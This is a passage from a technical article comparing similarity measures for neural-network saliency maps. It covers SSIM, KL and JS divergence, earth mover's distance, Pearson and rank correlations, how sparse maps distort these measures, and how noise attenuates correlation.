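If a single window covers both rows of the example and the constants are negligible, SSIM is 0.17, the same as Pearson correlation. The two are equal whenever the means and variances match, which may explain why the average SSIM in Rabbi and colleagues' comparisons was never more than 0.08 below the average Pearson correlation. With windows of three pixels, SSIM falls to about −0.09 because, in the two windows that contain both peaks, one map goes up where the other goes down. SSIM is sensitive to local arrangement, but it still penalizes small shifts heavily.

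SSIM also changes with scale. A map and an exact copy with doubled scores have an SSIM of only 0.64, so the maps need a common scale first. SSIM can also be misleading for signed maps. If b is the negative of a, the minus signs from the means and the covariance cancel, so SSIM is close to +1 wherever the constants are negligible, while Pearson correlation is −1.

Researchers disagree about whether SSIM suits saliency maps. *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) uses SSIM as its primary measure because people store and view saliency maps as images. In *Challenging the Black Box*, Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024) chose pixel-by-pixel measures, arguing that attribution maps usually lack the complex structure that would justify more elaborate ones.

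Correlation of gradient histograms compares the edges in the maps. The "gradient" here is the change in score from one pixel to the next, not the network's gradient. The measure divides each map into cells, makes a histogram of the edge directions in each cell, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the two lists of histograms. Adebayo and colleagues used cells of 16 by 16 pixels. A small peak can move within a cell of this size without changing the histogram, so the measure is robust to small shifts. A single row of pixels, like a or b, has too few edge directions for a useful comparison.

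In Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights, SSIM and the correlation of gradient histograms remained high for integrated gradients, but the signed rank correlation did not. The maps still showed the outlines of the image. How these measures handle signs may also have contributed, because the usual histogram puts dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges in the same bin, so a map and its negative have the same histograms.

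### Maps as probability distributions

If a map has no negative scores, dividing it by its sum turns it into a probability distribution p over the pixels. The simplest measure for two such distributions is histogram intersection, which gaze researchers call SIM:

SIM = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Each map in the example sums to 6. The distributions overlap only at pixels 4 and 5, by 1/6 each, so SIM is 1/3.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly q serves as an approximation of p:

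KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is infinite for the example because pixel 3 has a positive score in a and a score of zero in b. Software avoids this by adding a small number to the scores, but the result then depends on that number. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 6.4 if the number is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 1.5 if it is 0.001. KL(p, q) also generally differs from KL(q, p), which makes little sense when neither network is the reference. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, recommend using the sum of the two to compare saliency maps with each other.

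Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and always finite. It compares both distributions with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example, it is 0.40.

Nieradzik and colleagues use the name JS divergence for a different quantity. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, treat each score as the probability that the pixel is important, calculate a JS divergence for every pixel and average the results. This gives 0.23 for the example. Adding 94 blank pixels to each row would lower it to 0.01, while the usual version would stay at 0.40. Their study compared the maps that different attribution methods produced for a network that identifies wood species from microscope images. The average divergence was 0.05, which looks like close agreement,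 but the average Pearson correlation was only 0.17. The method closest to the experts' annotations was plain gradients by Pearson correlation and Grad-CAM by JS divergence.

Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change any of the three measures. Adding the same positive constant to two normalized maps makes them more alike by SIM and JS divergence, but doesn't change their Pearson correlation. For example, the nearly flat distributions (0.24, 0.26, 0.24, 0.26) and (0.24, 0.24, 0.26, 0.26) have a SIM of 0.98 and a JS divergence of 0.0006, but their Pearson correlation is zero because their small variations are unrelated.

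Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared the saliency maps of several types of image network with recordings of where people looked. For Vision Mamba, a recent alternative to convolutional networks and transformers, the overlap with the gaze maps was almost perfect, but the correlation was close to zero. Correlation is the better measure of whether the same regions stand out in both maps.

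### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance (EMD) takes into account how far apart the high scores are. Like the previous measures, it starts by dividing each map by its sum. The scores of one map can then be imagined as piles of earth that have to be moved to form the other:

EMD = min Σ fᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

where fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The minimum is over all plans that turn p into q. In the example, moving everything one pixel to the right turns a into b, and no other plan costs less, so the distance is one pixel.

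EMD differs most clearly from the other measures when shifts are larger. In a row of 100 pixels, moving the peak by 3 pixels or by 50 gives the same Pearson correlation (−0.02), cosine (0) and JS divergence (1), but the EMD is 3 pixels for the first shift and 50 for the second.

Published earth mover's distance scores are not always directly comparable. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) divides the distance by the largest possible distance between two pixels and subtracts the result from 1, so high values are good. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) leaves out the subtraction, so low values are good. The largest distance in the example is 5 pixels, so the score is 0.8 by the first definition and 0.2 by the second. The 2025 paper also takes absolute values of the attributions, because the distance requires non-negative values. An analyst who needs the signs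 can calculate separate distances for the positive and negative attributions.

EMD has two disadvantages. First, it requires solving an optimisation problem over all pairs of pixels, about 2.5 billion pairs for maps of 224 by 224 pixels but only 2,401 for a 7 by 7 grid. Bylinskii and colleagues shrank their maps to 1/32 of their size before computing it. Second, EMD can rate a map with a peak between another map's peaks as closer than a map that shares one of those peaks. Suppose one network's map has equal peaks at the four corners of a square. Its distance from a map with a single peak at one of these corners is 0.85 times the square's side length, but its distance from a map with a single peak in the centre, where the first map is blank, is only 0.71 times the side length. Pearson correlation would be higher for the map with the peak at a corner.

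### How the measures rank the same maps

Researchers who predict where people look have compared these measures in more detail, because their results depend on how well a predicted map matches recorded eye movements. Bylinskii and colleagues examined eight measures on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. Four measures compare whole maps, and the other four compare a map with the points where people looked. The following results are for simple reference maps, scored against a map of where viewers looked. Higher scores are better for Pearson correlation and SIM, and lower scores are better for KL divergence and EMD.

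| Reference map | Pearson | SIM | KL | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze of one viewer | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| Gaze recorded on another photograph | 0.20 | 0.34 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| Same score everywhere | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

One viewer's gaze on the same photograph is the best match by Pearson correlation and EMD, while the central blob is the best match by SIM and KL divergence. Even a completely uniform map beats the single viewer by KL divergence. One person looks at only a few places in two seconds, so the resulting map is zero at many points where others looked. KL divergence heavily penalizes those zeros because it treats them as zero probability of anyone looking there.

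In another test, Bylinskii and colleagues took the true gaze maps and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. They measured how much each score worsened as a percentage of the gap between a perfect score and a uniform map's score. The result was 2 per cent for EMD, 15 per cent for Pearson correlation, 33 per cent for SIM and 122 per cent for KL divergence. EMD hardly changes because density only has to move a short distance from neighbouring pixels to fill the gaps.

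The measures agreed better on the gaze-prediction systems submitted to a public benchmark. Pearson correlation, SIM, EMD and two of the point-based measures ranked these systems similarly, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98, while KL divergence was again an outlier. Much of the disagreement came from differences in blur, scale and the weight given to the centre of the image. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) found that the measures agreed closely once each system's maps had been adjusted for these differences and converted into probability distributions. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) also found more consistent rankings after conversion, although the measures still disagreed somewhat when they were all applied to the same maps.

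Attribution researchers have adopted many of these measures. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, used ten of them to compare saliency maps with the maps built into a network designed to be interpretable. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) still uses SIM and a point-based measure from gaze research. Conversion is harder to adopt, because gaze researchers can adjust blur and scale until the maps best predict recorded eye movements, but there is no equivalent recording to fit when comparing two networks.

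Different measures can rank networks in the same order but with different gaps between their scores. In Rabbi and colleagues' study, Pearson correlation, SSIM and the top-20-per-cent Jaccard index ranked the five networks identically by how closely the compressed copies matched the originals, for both attribution methods and both levels of compression. But for LIME maps of the 4-bit copies, VGG19 scored 0.83 and DenseNet161 scored 0.98 by Pearson correlation, against 0.44 and 0.78 by the Jaccard index. A chart of the networks based on these scores would therefore look different depending on the measure.

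### The case for correlation

Pearson correlation is a sensible default for comparing the maps of two networks. It removes the arbitrary scale of gradients, takes only a few operations per pixel, treats both maps alike, accepts negative scores and has a familiar, fixed range. Its expected value is zero for independent noise, although real maps of the same image can correlate for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar baseline for other measures when they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. The average rank correlations, SSIM and correlation of gradient histograms were all within 0.002 of zero. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend either Pearson correlation or a closely related point-based measure for benchmarks like theirs, because both make few assumptions about the maps and treat missing and superfluous high scores equally.

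Correlation discards overall magnitude. If one network's output responds a hundred times as strongly as another's to every pixel, the correlation between their maps is still 1. This is usually desirable for gradients of logits. Integrated gradients scores, however, add up to a change in output, so their size is informative, and the analyst should report the ratio of the two maps' norms alongside the correlation.

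It also ignores where pixels are relative to each other, which is why a one-pixel shift lowers r to 0.17. Blurring both maps first makes the comparison less sensitive to small shifts. Replacing each pixel in a and b with the average of itself and its two neighbours, with zeros beyond the ends, raises r to 0.52. Too much blur makes unrelated maps look similar, so the amount of blur should depend on how large a shift the analyst considers unimportant. Noise also lowers the correlation, and a few extreme scores can dominate it, so the result is worth checking with at least one measure that has different weaknesses.

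| Measure | What it ignores | What it rewards | Maps it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Positive scaling, added constants, pixel positions | Scores above and below the mean at the same pixels | Signed or unsigned maps with many informative pixels |
| Cosine similarity | Positive scaling, pixel positions, shared blank areas | High scores of the same sign at the same pixels | Signed maps in which zero means no contribution |
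| Spearman and Kendall correlation | Any change that keeps the order, pixel positions | The same order of pixels, including unimportant ones | Maps with different contrast or extreme scores, and few ties |
| Top-k overlap and Jaccard index | Everything except which pixels are in the top k | The same selection of important pixels | Maps with a clear set of top pixels |
| SSIM | Little; in signed maps, sometimes a reversal of sign | Similar level, contrast and pattern in each window | Unsigned, image-like maps on a common scale |
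| Correlation of gradient histograms | Small shifts within a cell, often the direction of edges | Similar outlines in the same cells | Detailed maps with visible edges |
| SIM and JS divergence | Positive scaling, pixel positions | Similar shares of the total score at the same pixels | Unsigned maps without a large constant background |
| KL divergence | Positive scaling, pixel positions | No zeros where the reference map has high scores | Unsigned maps with a clear reference and no true zeros |
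| Earth mover's distance | Positive scaling | High scores close together, even without overlap | Unsigned maps on a coarse grid, when small shifts should count little |

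## How sparse maps distort correlation

Pearson correlation suits maps with many informative pixels. In a sparse map, a few pixels carry nearly all the importance and the rest are at or near zero. Any two sparse maps match on most pixels because both are blank there. Correlation between such maps depends on how the measure handles the blank pixels, on the order of scores barely above zero, or on a single very high score.

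### Where sparse maps come from

Some attribution methods produce zeros by design. The original Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero (rectification) so that the map contains only regions that raise the class score. Rectification also limits how low a correlation can go. Two signed maps that are exact opposites correlate at −1, but after rectification they share no active pixels, and their correlation is only slightly below zero if the active areas are small.

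LIME produces zeros when the software limits the number of features in an explanation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a default limit of ten, which makes LIME's explanations sparser than those of other methods and its remaining scores generally higher. The study therefore compares methods only by their rankings and top-ten lists. A limit of ten would leave 140 of the patches in a 150-patch image at exactly zero.

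LIME scores can also be close to zero even when no limit is set. The standard software adds a penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero, and Tan and colleagues show that this penalty can dominate the fit. With 20 patches and the default settings for images, an altered copy with one patch replaced has a weight of about 10⁻⁷ in the fit, and a copy with half the patches replaced about 10⁻⁷⁰. The network's outputs for these copies therefore hardly affect the coefficients. Pearson correlation does not depend on scale, so its value for two such maps looks ordinary even if the tiny differences within each map are mostly sampling noise.

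Thresholding also produces sparse maps, and so does any method that accurately locates a small object. A bird of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2 per cent of an image of 224 by 224 pixels and may occupy a single cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid. If two such maps each have one active cell and zeros elsewhere, their correlation is 1 if the active cells coincide and −0.02 otherwise.

### Shared zeros

Suppose a map has 100 pixels, of which five have a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. For two such maps with m active pixels in common, Pearson correlation reduces to

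r = (m − 0.25) / 4.75

where 0.25 is the number of shared active pixels expected by chance (5 × 5 / 100). The table adds cosine similarity, the Jaccard index of the active pixels, and simple pixel agreement, the share of all pixels with the same score in both maps.

| Shared active pixels (m) | Pearson | Cosine | Jaccard | Pixel agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
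| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pixel agreement is misleading here because it counts shared zeros. At m = 2, the maps match on 94 of 100 pixels, but 92 of these are zero in both. Even maps with no active pixel in common agree on 90 per cent of pixels. The cosine and the Jaccard index exclude shared zeros, and Pearson correlation largely corrects for them by subtracting the means.

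Pearson correlation has a different problem in this example because it can't go below −0.05. A value of −1 would require each map to be active exactly where the other is blank, which is possible for maps with equal numbers of active pixels only if each has 50. Unrelated maps also usually score close to −0.05, since 77 per cent of random pairs with five active pixels per map have none in common. A score near −0.05 therefore doesn't show whether one network systematically avoids the pixels that another depends on or the two maps are unrelated.

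Correlation scores a small shift the same as a large one, as it did with the single peaks in a row of 100 pixels. If the 100 pixels are arranged as a 10 by 10 grid and the active pixels form a vertical bar in the first column, moving the bar to the second column or to the ninth gives the same correlation with the original map, −0.05. Two networks that respond to opposite edges of the same narrow object would appear as different as two that respond to different objects.

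Adding blank pixels raises r, as it did for the six-pixel maps a and b. If two maps share two of their five active pixels, r is −0.20 for maps of 10 pixels, 0.20 for 20 pixels, 0.37 for 100 and 0.40 for 1,000. As the blank area grows, r approaches the cosine. Adding a black border to every photograph could therefore raise the correlation between two networks' maps, if both maps are zero on the border.

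A difference in sparsity lowers the correlation between two maps even when they agree on location. Suppose two networks produce binary maps of 100 pixels, one with five active pixels and the other with 20, including the same five. Their correlation is 0.46, the highest possible for maps with these numbers of active pixels. The cosine similarity is 0.50 and the Jaccard index is 0.25. A low correlation between a sparse map and a diffuse one may therefore mean only that one is more concentrated.

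### Ranks of unimportant pixels

Real maps often have tiny scores where the example has zeros. Suppose two maps have the same five peaks in the same order, and the other 95 pixels have near-zero scores, ordered randomly and independently in each map. Spearman correlation then averages 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across random orders. Kendall correlation averages 0.10, because only 485 of the 4,950 pixel pairs include a peak, and the other 4,465 are, on average, as often discordant as concordant.

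Pearson correlation depends on the size of the scores. If the peaks have scores of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 and the other scores lie between 0 and 0.1, r is above 0.999. Someone interested in the important pixels would accept this result and reject the Spearman correlation.

If the 95 near-zero scores are replaced with exact zeros in both maps, they all share a single average rank and the Spearman correlation is 1. If they are zero in one map and random in the other, the correlation is 0.38. Neither replacement changes the peaks. Rounding the scores or rectifying the maps can therefore move a Spearman correlation from near zero to 1 without any change in what the networks respond to.

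### One extreme pixel

Pearson correlation fails in the opposite situation, when one pixel has a far higher score than all the others. Suppose two 100-pixel maps share this top pixel and their other 99 pixels vary independently. If the top pixel's score exceeds the average of the others by 10 times their standard deviation, r is about 0.50. At 30 times, r is about 0.90.

r can be high even when the other 99 pixels have opposite patterns in the two maps. If each lies as far above the average in one map as it lies below the average in the other, and the extreme pixel is still at 30 standard deviations, r is 0.80, while Spearman correlation is −0.94. An easy check is to remove the highest pixel of each map and recalculate r. A large drop shows that the correlation describes one location and not the map as a whole, though the first result may still be right, since that pixel may be the one that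 matters.

### Ties and blank maps

Ties affect top-k overlap when k is larger than the number of active pixels. For example, two 100-pixel maps might each have five active pixels, with none in common. Selecting the top 20 per cent of each map then means filling 15 of the 20 places with zeros. If the software breaks ties by position, it may select the same 15 blank pixels in both maps and report an overlap of 0.75. With random tie-breaking, the expected overlap is 0.19, about the same as for two unrelated selections. Analysts should therefore break ties at random or limit k to the number of non-zero pixels.

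Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation are undefined for a map that has the same score everywhere, such as the empty Grad-CAM maps that Klein and colleagues obtained for transformers. Software typically returns "not a number", which some averaging functions skip without warning.

How blank maps are handled can change a model distance considerably. If one network has blank maps for 30 of 100 images and its other 70 maps correlate with another network's at 0.8, leaving out the blank maps gives an average of 0.8, while entering them as zero gives 0.56. Neither choice is clearly right. A blank rectified map can be informative because it means that no region of the layer raised the class score. If both networks have a blank map for the same image, they agree in a sense that correlation can't express. It is best to report the number of blank maps for each network separately from the average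 correlation of the rest. For Grad-CAM, the analyst can also use the signed map from before rectification, which usually isn't constant. Near-blank maps need a minimum norm, set in advance, below which they count as blank.

### The dispute over rank correlation in language processing

Researchers who explain language networks have argued about these problems for several years. Their maps have one score per token (a word or part of a word). The argument began with attention weights, which in some networks set how much each token contributes to an internal summary of the text. Jain and Wallace claimed in 2019 that attention weights are not valid explanations, partly because their ranking of tokens correlated weakly with the rankings from attribution methods.

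Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether attribution methods agree well enough to serve as a standard. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP. They used two networks: DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older design that processes text token by token in both directions. They trained three copies of each on five datasets and applied the methods to 500 test examples per dataset. Excluding pairs of methods with closely related algorithms, the average Kendall correlation between methods was 0.27 overall, 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT.

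Neely and colleagues rejected agreement as a test of quality, because several different rankings may describe a network's behaviour equally well. If agreement were a valid test, at most one of the methods could be close to correct for DistilBERT. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), also objects to rank correlation itself. For one sentence from a film review, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.01.

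Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, propose Pearson correlation as the solution. They illustrate the problem with two invented explanations of the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." The first gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the six other words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. The second gives "great" 0.80 and the others scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. Kendall correlation is −0.43 and Pearson correlation is 0.99. They prefer Pearson because both explanations separate the important word from the unimportant ones. But the Pearson result depends on the one extreme score, and without "great" it is exactly −1.

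They then compared four attribution methods on the same two kinds of network, with four datasets and five training runs each. Pearson correlation was higher than Kendall correlation nearly everywhere, which they took as a sign that Kendall correlation overreacts to small differences between unimportant tokens. This inference is weak, because the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores, they are related by

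τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

so a Pearson correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.30 even if small scores cause no special trouble. The table applies this formula to Jukić and colleagues' results for one pair of methods, DeepLIFT and the SHAP approximation based on integrated gradients, on the BiLSTM.

| Texts | Pearson | Kendall expected from the formula | Kendall observed |
|---|---|---|---|
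| Film snippets, subjective or objective | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Questions | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Full film reviews | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The formula explains the whole gap in the first two datasets but not in the last two, where the order of unimportant tokens may have lowered Kendall correlation further. The comparison is approximate because saliency scores are not normally distributed and these figures are averages over many texts.

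Switching to Pearson correlation didn't remove the disagreement either. For DistilBERT, the average correlation across all pairs of methods was between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the dataset. Neely and colleagues report in a footnote to their 2022 follow-up that Spearman and Pearson correlation gave results similar to Kendall correlation. The low agreement between methods is therefore mostly real, even if rank correlation exaggerates it in some cases.

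More worryingly, the choice of correlation measure can determine whether a change in training appears to raise or lower agreement between attribution methods. Jukić and colleagues retrained their networks with a penalty that keeps the internal representations of a text's tokens from becoming too similar, then measured whether the methods agreed better. For the BiLSTM on full film reviews, Kendall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.52 while Pearson correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.64. On the film snippets, Kendall correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48 while Pearson correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.70.

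Later researchers have not settled on one measure. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) chose Spearman correlation to compare image maps with human-made maps because the maps were sparse and far from normally distributed. Lack of normality is a good reason to distrust the usual significance test for Pearson correlation, but it doesn't make the ranks of near-zero pixels meaningful. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* ranks the regions within each image, averages the ranks over a dataset and calculates the Pearson correlation of the averages. Spearman correlation would rank the averages again, so a tiny difference between two nearly tied regions would become a difference of a full rank. Its results with Spearman correlation were similar but slightly less stable.

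All the comparisons of language networks hold the network fixed and vary the attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a baseline, a path, a way of altering inputs and a definition of what a missing feature does to the output. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and there is no reason to expect their scores to agree. Comparing two networks with one method avoids most of this difficulty, so a correlation of 0.11 between methods for DistilBERT doesn't indicate how similar two networks' maps should be. The problems with ranks and extreme scores are the same in both settings because they arise from the arithmetic of correlation.

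### Overlap corrected for chance

Top-k overlap avoids the problems with ranks and extreme scores, but like the Jaccard index it has a chance level that depends on k. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used it to compare networks that differ only in the random choices made during training, selecting the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features. Two random selections have expected overlaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 at these levels, so the raw values are not comparable with one another. The usual correction for chance is

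corrected overlap = (m/k − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

for maps of n pixels with m of their top k in common. It is 0 on average for random selections and 1 for identical ones. A raw overlap of 0.30 becomes 0.26 if k is 5 per cent of the pixels but only 0.07 if k is 25 per cent.

For k = 5 and n = 100, the corrected overlap has the same formula as r in the binary example. It is the Pearson correlation of two maps after thresholding both at their top k pixels, so it has the same lower limit close to zero for small k and can't distinguish near misses from distant ones. It also assumes that unrelated maps have their top pixels at random positions.

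Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, handle shared zeros differently. For each token, they calculate the share of maps that have it in their top k, then average these shares over the tokens that appear in at least one top k. Tokens that every map leaves out therefore can't inflate the score. For two maps, a token in only one top k still contributes one half, so the score equals (1 + Jaccard index)/2. Two maps with no top-k tokens in common score 0.5, which readers who expect zero for complete disagreement could easily misread.

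Kamp and colleagues also let k vary, setting it to the number of peaks in each map. A peak is a token that scores above the average and above both its neighbours. In texts averaging 21 tokens, this gave a mean k of 4.5 for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. It raised the agreement of gradient times input with the other methods by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, but by only 0.02 compared with a fixed k of 4, and there was no gain over fixed values above 5. Because k also strongly affects the overlap expected by chance, reporting chance-corrected overlap at several fixed values of k is simpler and easier to interpret.

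### Tolerance for small shifts

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues adapt top-k overlap to allow for near misses. They count a top pixel of one map as a match if it lies within w pixels, horizontally and vertically, of any top pixel of the other. This gives one overlap score in each direction, and an analyst comparing two networks can average the two because neither network is the reference. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's saliency score with the average over its neighbourhood before ranking.

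Their experiments compared maps of the same network before and after small changes to the image. For the top 1,000 pixels in one photograph of a flower, the ordinary overlap was 0.14. The two scores were 0.25 and 0.37 with a one-pixel tolerance, and 0.40 and 0.62 with a two-pixel tolerance. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a one-pixel tolerance raised the overlap from about 0.40 to above 0.90 in one direction.

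Part of such a gain comes from a higher chance level. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues selected the top 100. If these were scattered at random, about 70 per cent of the image would lie within one pixel of them, so an unrelated map would score about 0.70. After correction for chance, the score would rise from 0.31 to 0.67. If the top pixels formed a compact block, the chance level would be much lower and more of the gain would remain. The correction therefore has to use the area the enlarged selection actually covers.

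Pooling the scores into regions also allows for small shifts and reduces sparsity, but the result depends on where the region borders fall. Suppose the 10 by 10 grid is divided into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and the scores in each block are added up. If a vertical bar in rows 1 to 5 moves from the third column to the fourth, it stays in the same blocks and the correlation is 1. If it moves from the fourth to the fifth, it enters new blocks and the correlation is −0.13. Averaging the results over several positions of the blocks reduces this dependence. Superpixels make accidental splits less likely, but they differ in size. Adding up their scores favours large superpixels, while averaging favours small ones with a few high scores.

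Earth mover's distance needs no regions and increases with the length of the shift, but faint background scores can make it too small. If the 95 blank pixels scored 0.1 instead of 0, they would hold almost two thirds of each map's total. Most of this background would not have to move because it is the same in both maps, so the distance for a shift of eight columns would fall from 8 pixels to 2.5. The distance is therefore most useful for non-negative maps whose background is zero, and it is undefined for blank maps.

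### Choosing a second measure

A second measure helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares methods that score training documents instead of parts of an input, reports Spearman correlation, Kendall correlation and rank-biased overlap. Spearman and Kendall correlation share a weakness, so rank-biased overlap adds most of the extra information. The next table shows three of the measures for the 100-pixel examples.

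| Two maps with | Pearson | Spearman | Corrected top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same five dominant peaks, other pixels in random order | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| The same extreme pixel, other pixels reversed | 0.80 | −0.94 | 0.16 |
| Five equal peaks moved by one column, zeros elsewhere | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Five equal peaks moved by eight columns, zeros elsewhere | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

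Pearson correlation and corrected overlap work well together for comparing sparse maps. If both are high, the maps share their important pixels. If the correlation is high but the overlap is low, one or two extreme pixels probably dominate the correlation. If both are low, the peaks may still be close together, so the analyst should also compute earth mover's distance or correlate pooled maps before concluding that the networks depend on different parts of the image.

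## How noise lowers correlation, and what can be done

Noise can also cause a low correlation. If an analyst runs LIME twice on the same network and photograph, or trains the same network again from a different random start, the second map differs from the first. The part of the map that changes is usually unrelated to any other network's map, so it lowers the correlation between networks. It lowers some correlations much more than others, so it can change which networks appear most alike.

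### Three sources of variation

LIME, SmoothGrad and practical versions of SHAP use random sampling, so each run gives a slightly different map. For this reason, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats a SHAP explanation as one draw from a distribution.

A plain gradient map is deterministic, but it can change a great deal when the image changes by an amount too small to see. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x) has a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its gradient, 1 + 10 × cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. A second network with the same trend and a slightly shifted ripple would give almost the same outputs but often a very different gradient.

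The third source is the training seed, the number that starts the random number generator used in training. It determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two networks with the same architecture, training data and settings but different seeds can be equally accurate and still have different maps.

Whether this variation counts as noise depends on the question. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) suggests averaging over a factor if the reported result does not name its value and its values are interchangeable. The claim "ResNet18 depends on the background more than VGG19" names two architectures but no seeds, so differences between seeds are noise. But a hospital about to install a particular network needs to know what that network depends on, including any dependence that comes from its seed.

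| Source of variation | Question about one trained network | Question about an architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling inside the attribution method | Noise | Noise |
| Gradients that change rapidly between similar images | Noise if the question is about images of this kind, not if it is about this exact image | The same |
| Training seed | Part of the answer | Noise |

### The attenuation formula

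Suppose network A's map is a + e, where a is the part that recurs when chance is drawn again and e is the noise. Network B's map is b + f in the same way. If the noise in each map is unrelated to the other map and to the recurring parts, it adds nothing to the covariance but increases both variances:

r_observed = Cov(a, b) / √((Var a + Var e) × (Var b + Var f))

The reliability of A's map is the share of its variance that recurs:

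ρ_A = Var a / (Var a + Var e)

The total variance of A's map is therefore Var a / ρ_A, and that of B's map is Var b / ρ_B. Substituting these into the first formula gives

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

where r_true is the correlation between a and b. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation.

Reliability is easy to estimate because two noisy versions of the same map share only a. Their covariance is Var a and each has variance Var a + Var e, so their correlation is the reliability, ρ_A. When comparing architectures, the analyst trains two copies of the same architecture with different seeds and correlates their maps.

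The same network can have several reliabilities, depending on which sources of randomness vary. Suppose two LIME runs on one trained network correlate at 0.8, while LIME maps of two copies trained with different seeds correlate at 0.4. Then 20 per cent of the variance comes from LIME's sampling, 40 per cent is specific to the trained copy, and 40 per cent is shared across copies. The reliability is 0.8 for questions about that copy and 0.4 for questions about the architecture. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* similarly separates the two sources by using one seed for training and another for the attribution method.

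Attenuation can change which of two pairs of models appears more similar. Suppose the maps of two architectures have a true correlation of 0.9 but reliabilities of 0.3. The observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.27. Another pair has a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.8, so its observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.40. An analyst who ignores reliability would wrongly conclude that the second pair is more similar.

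### Why dividing by the reliability can fail

Dividing the observed correlation by √(ρ_A × ρ_B) undoes the attenuation: 0.27/0.3 is 0.9 and 0.40/0.8 is 0.5. This works well when the reliabilities are high. For example, if the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.48. Estimating both reliabilities 0.05 too low gives a corrected value of 0.64, and estimating them 0.05 too high gives 0.56. If both reliabilities are 0.1, the observed correlation is 0.06, and the same errors give 1.2 and 0.4.

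Li and Ni ran into this problem with two scores that measure how difficult a training image is for a network. They correlated the scores across about 500 images in each of 100 classes and estimated the reliabilities from two seeds. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000. Using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve the problem. Li and Ni prove that the expected squared error is still infinite under fairly general conditions, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

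Their alternative is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of their confidence ranges, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 50 units (the equivalent of pixels) and reliabilities of 0.2, the method made no correction in 87 per cent of runs. With 500 units, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. A 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map has only 49 values, so the method will rarely correct the correlation for a single image unless the reliability is high. Averaging the correlations over the whole probe set first and dividing once is better.

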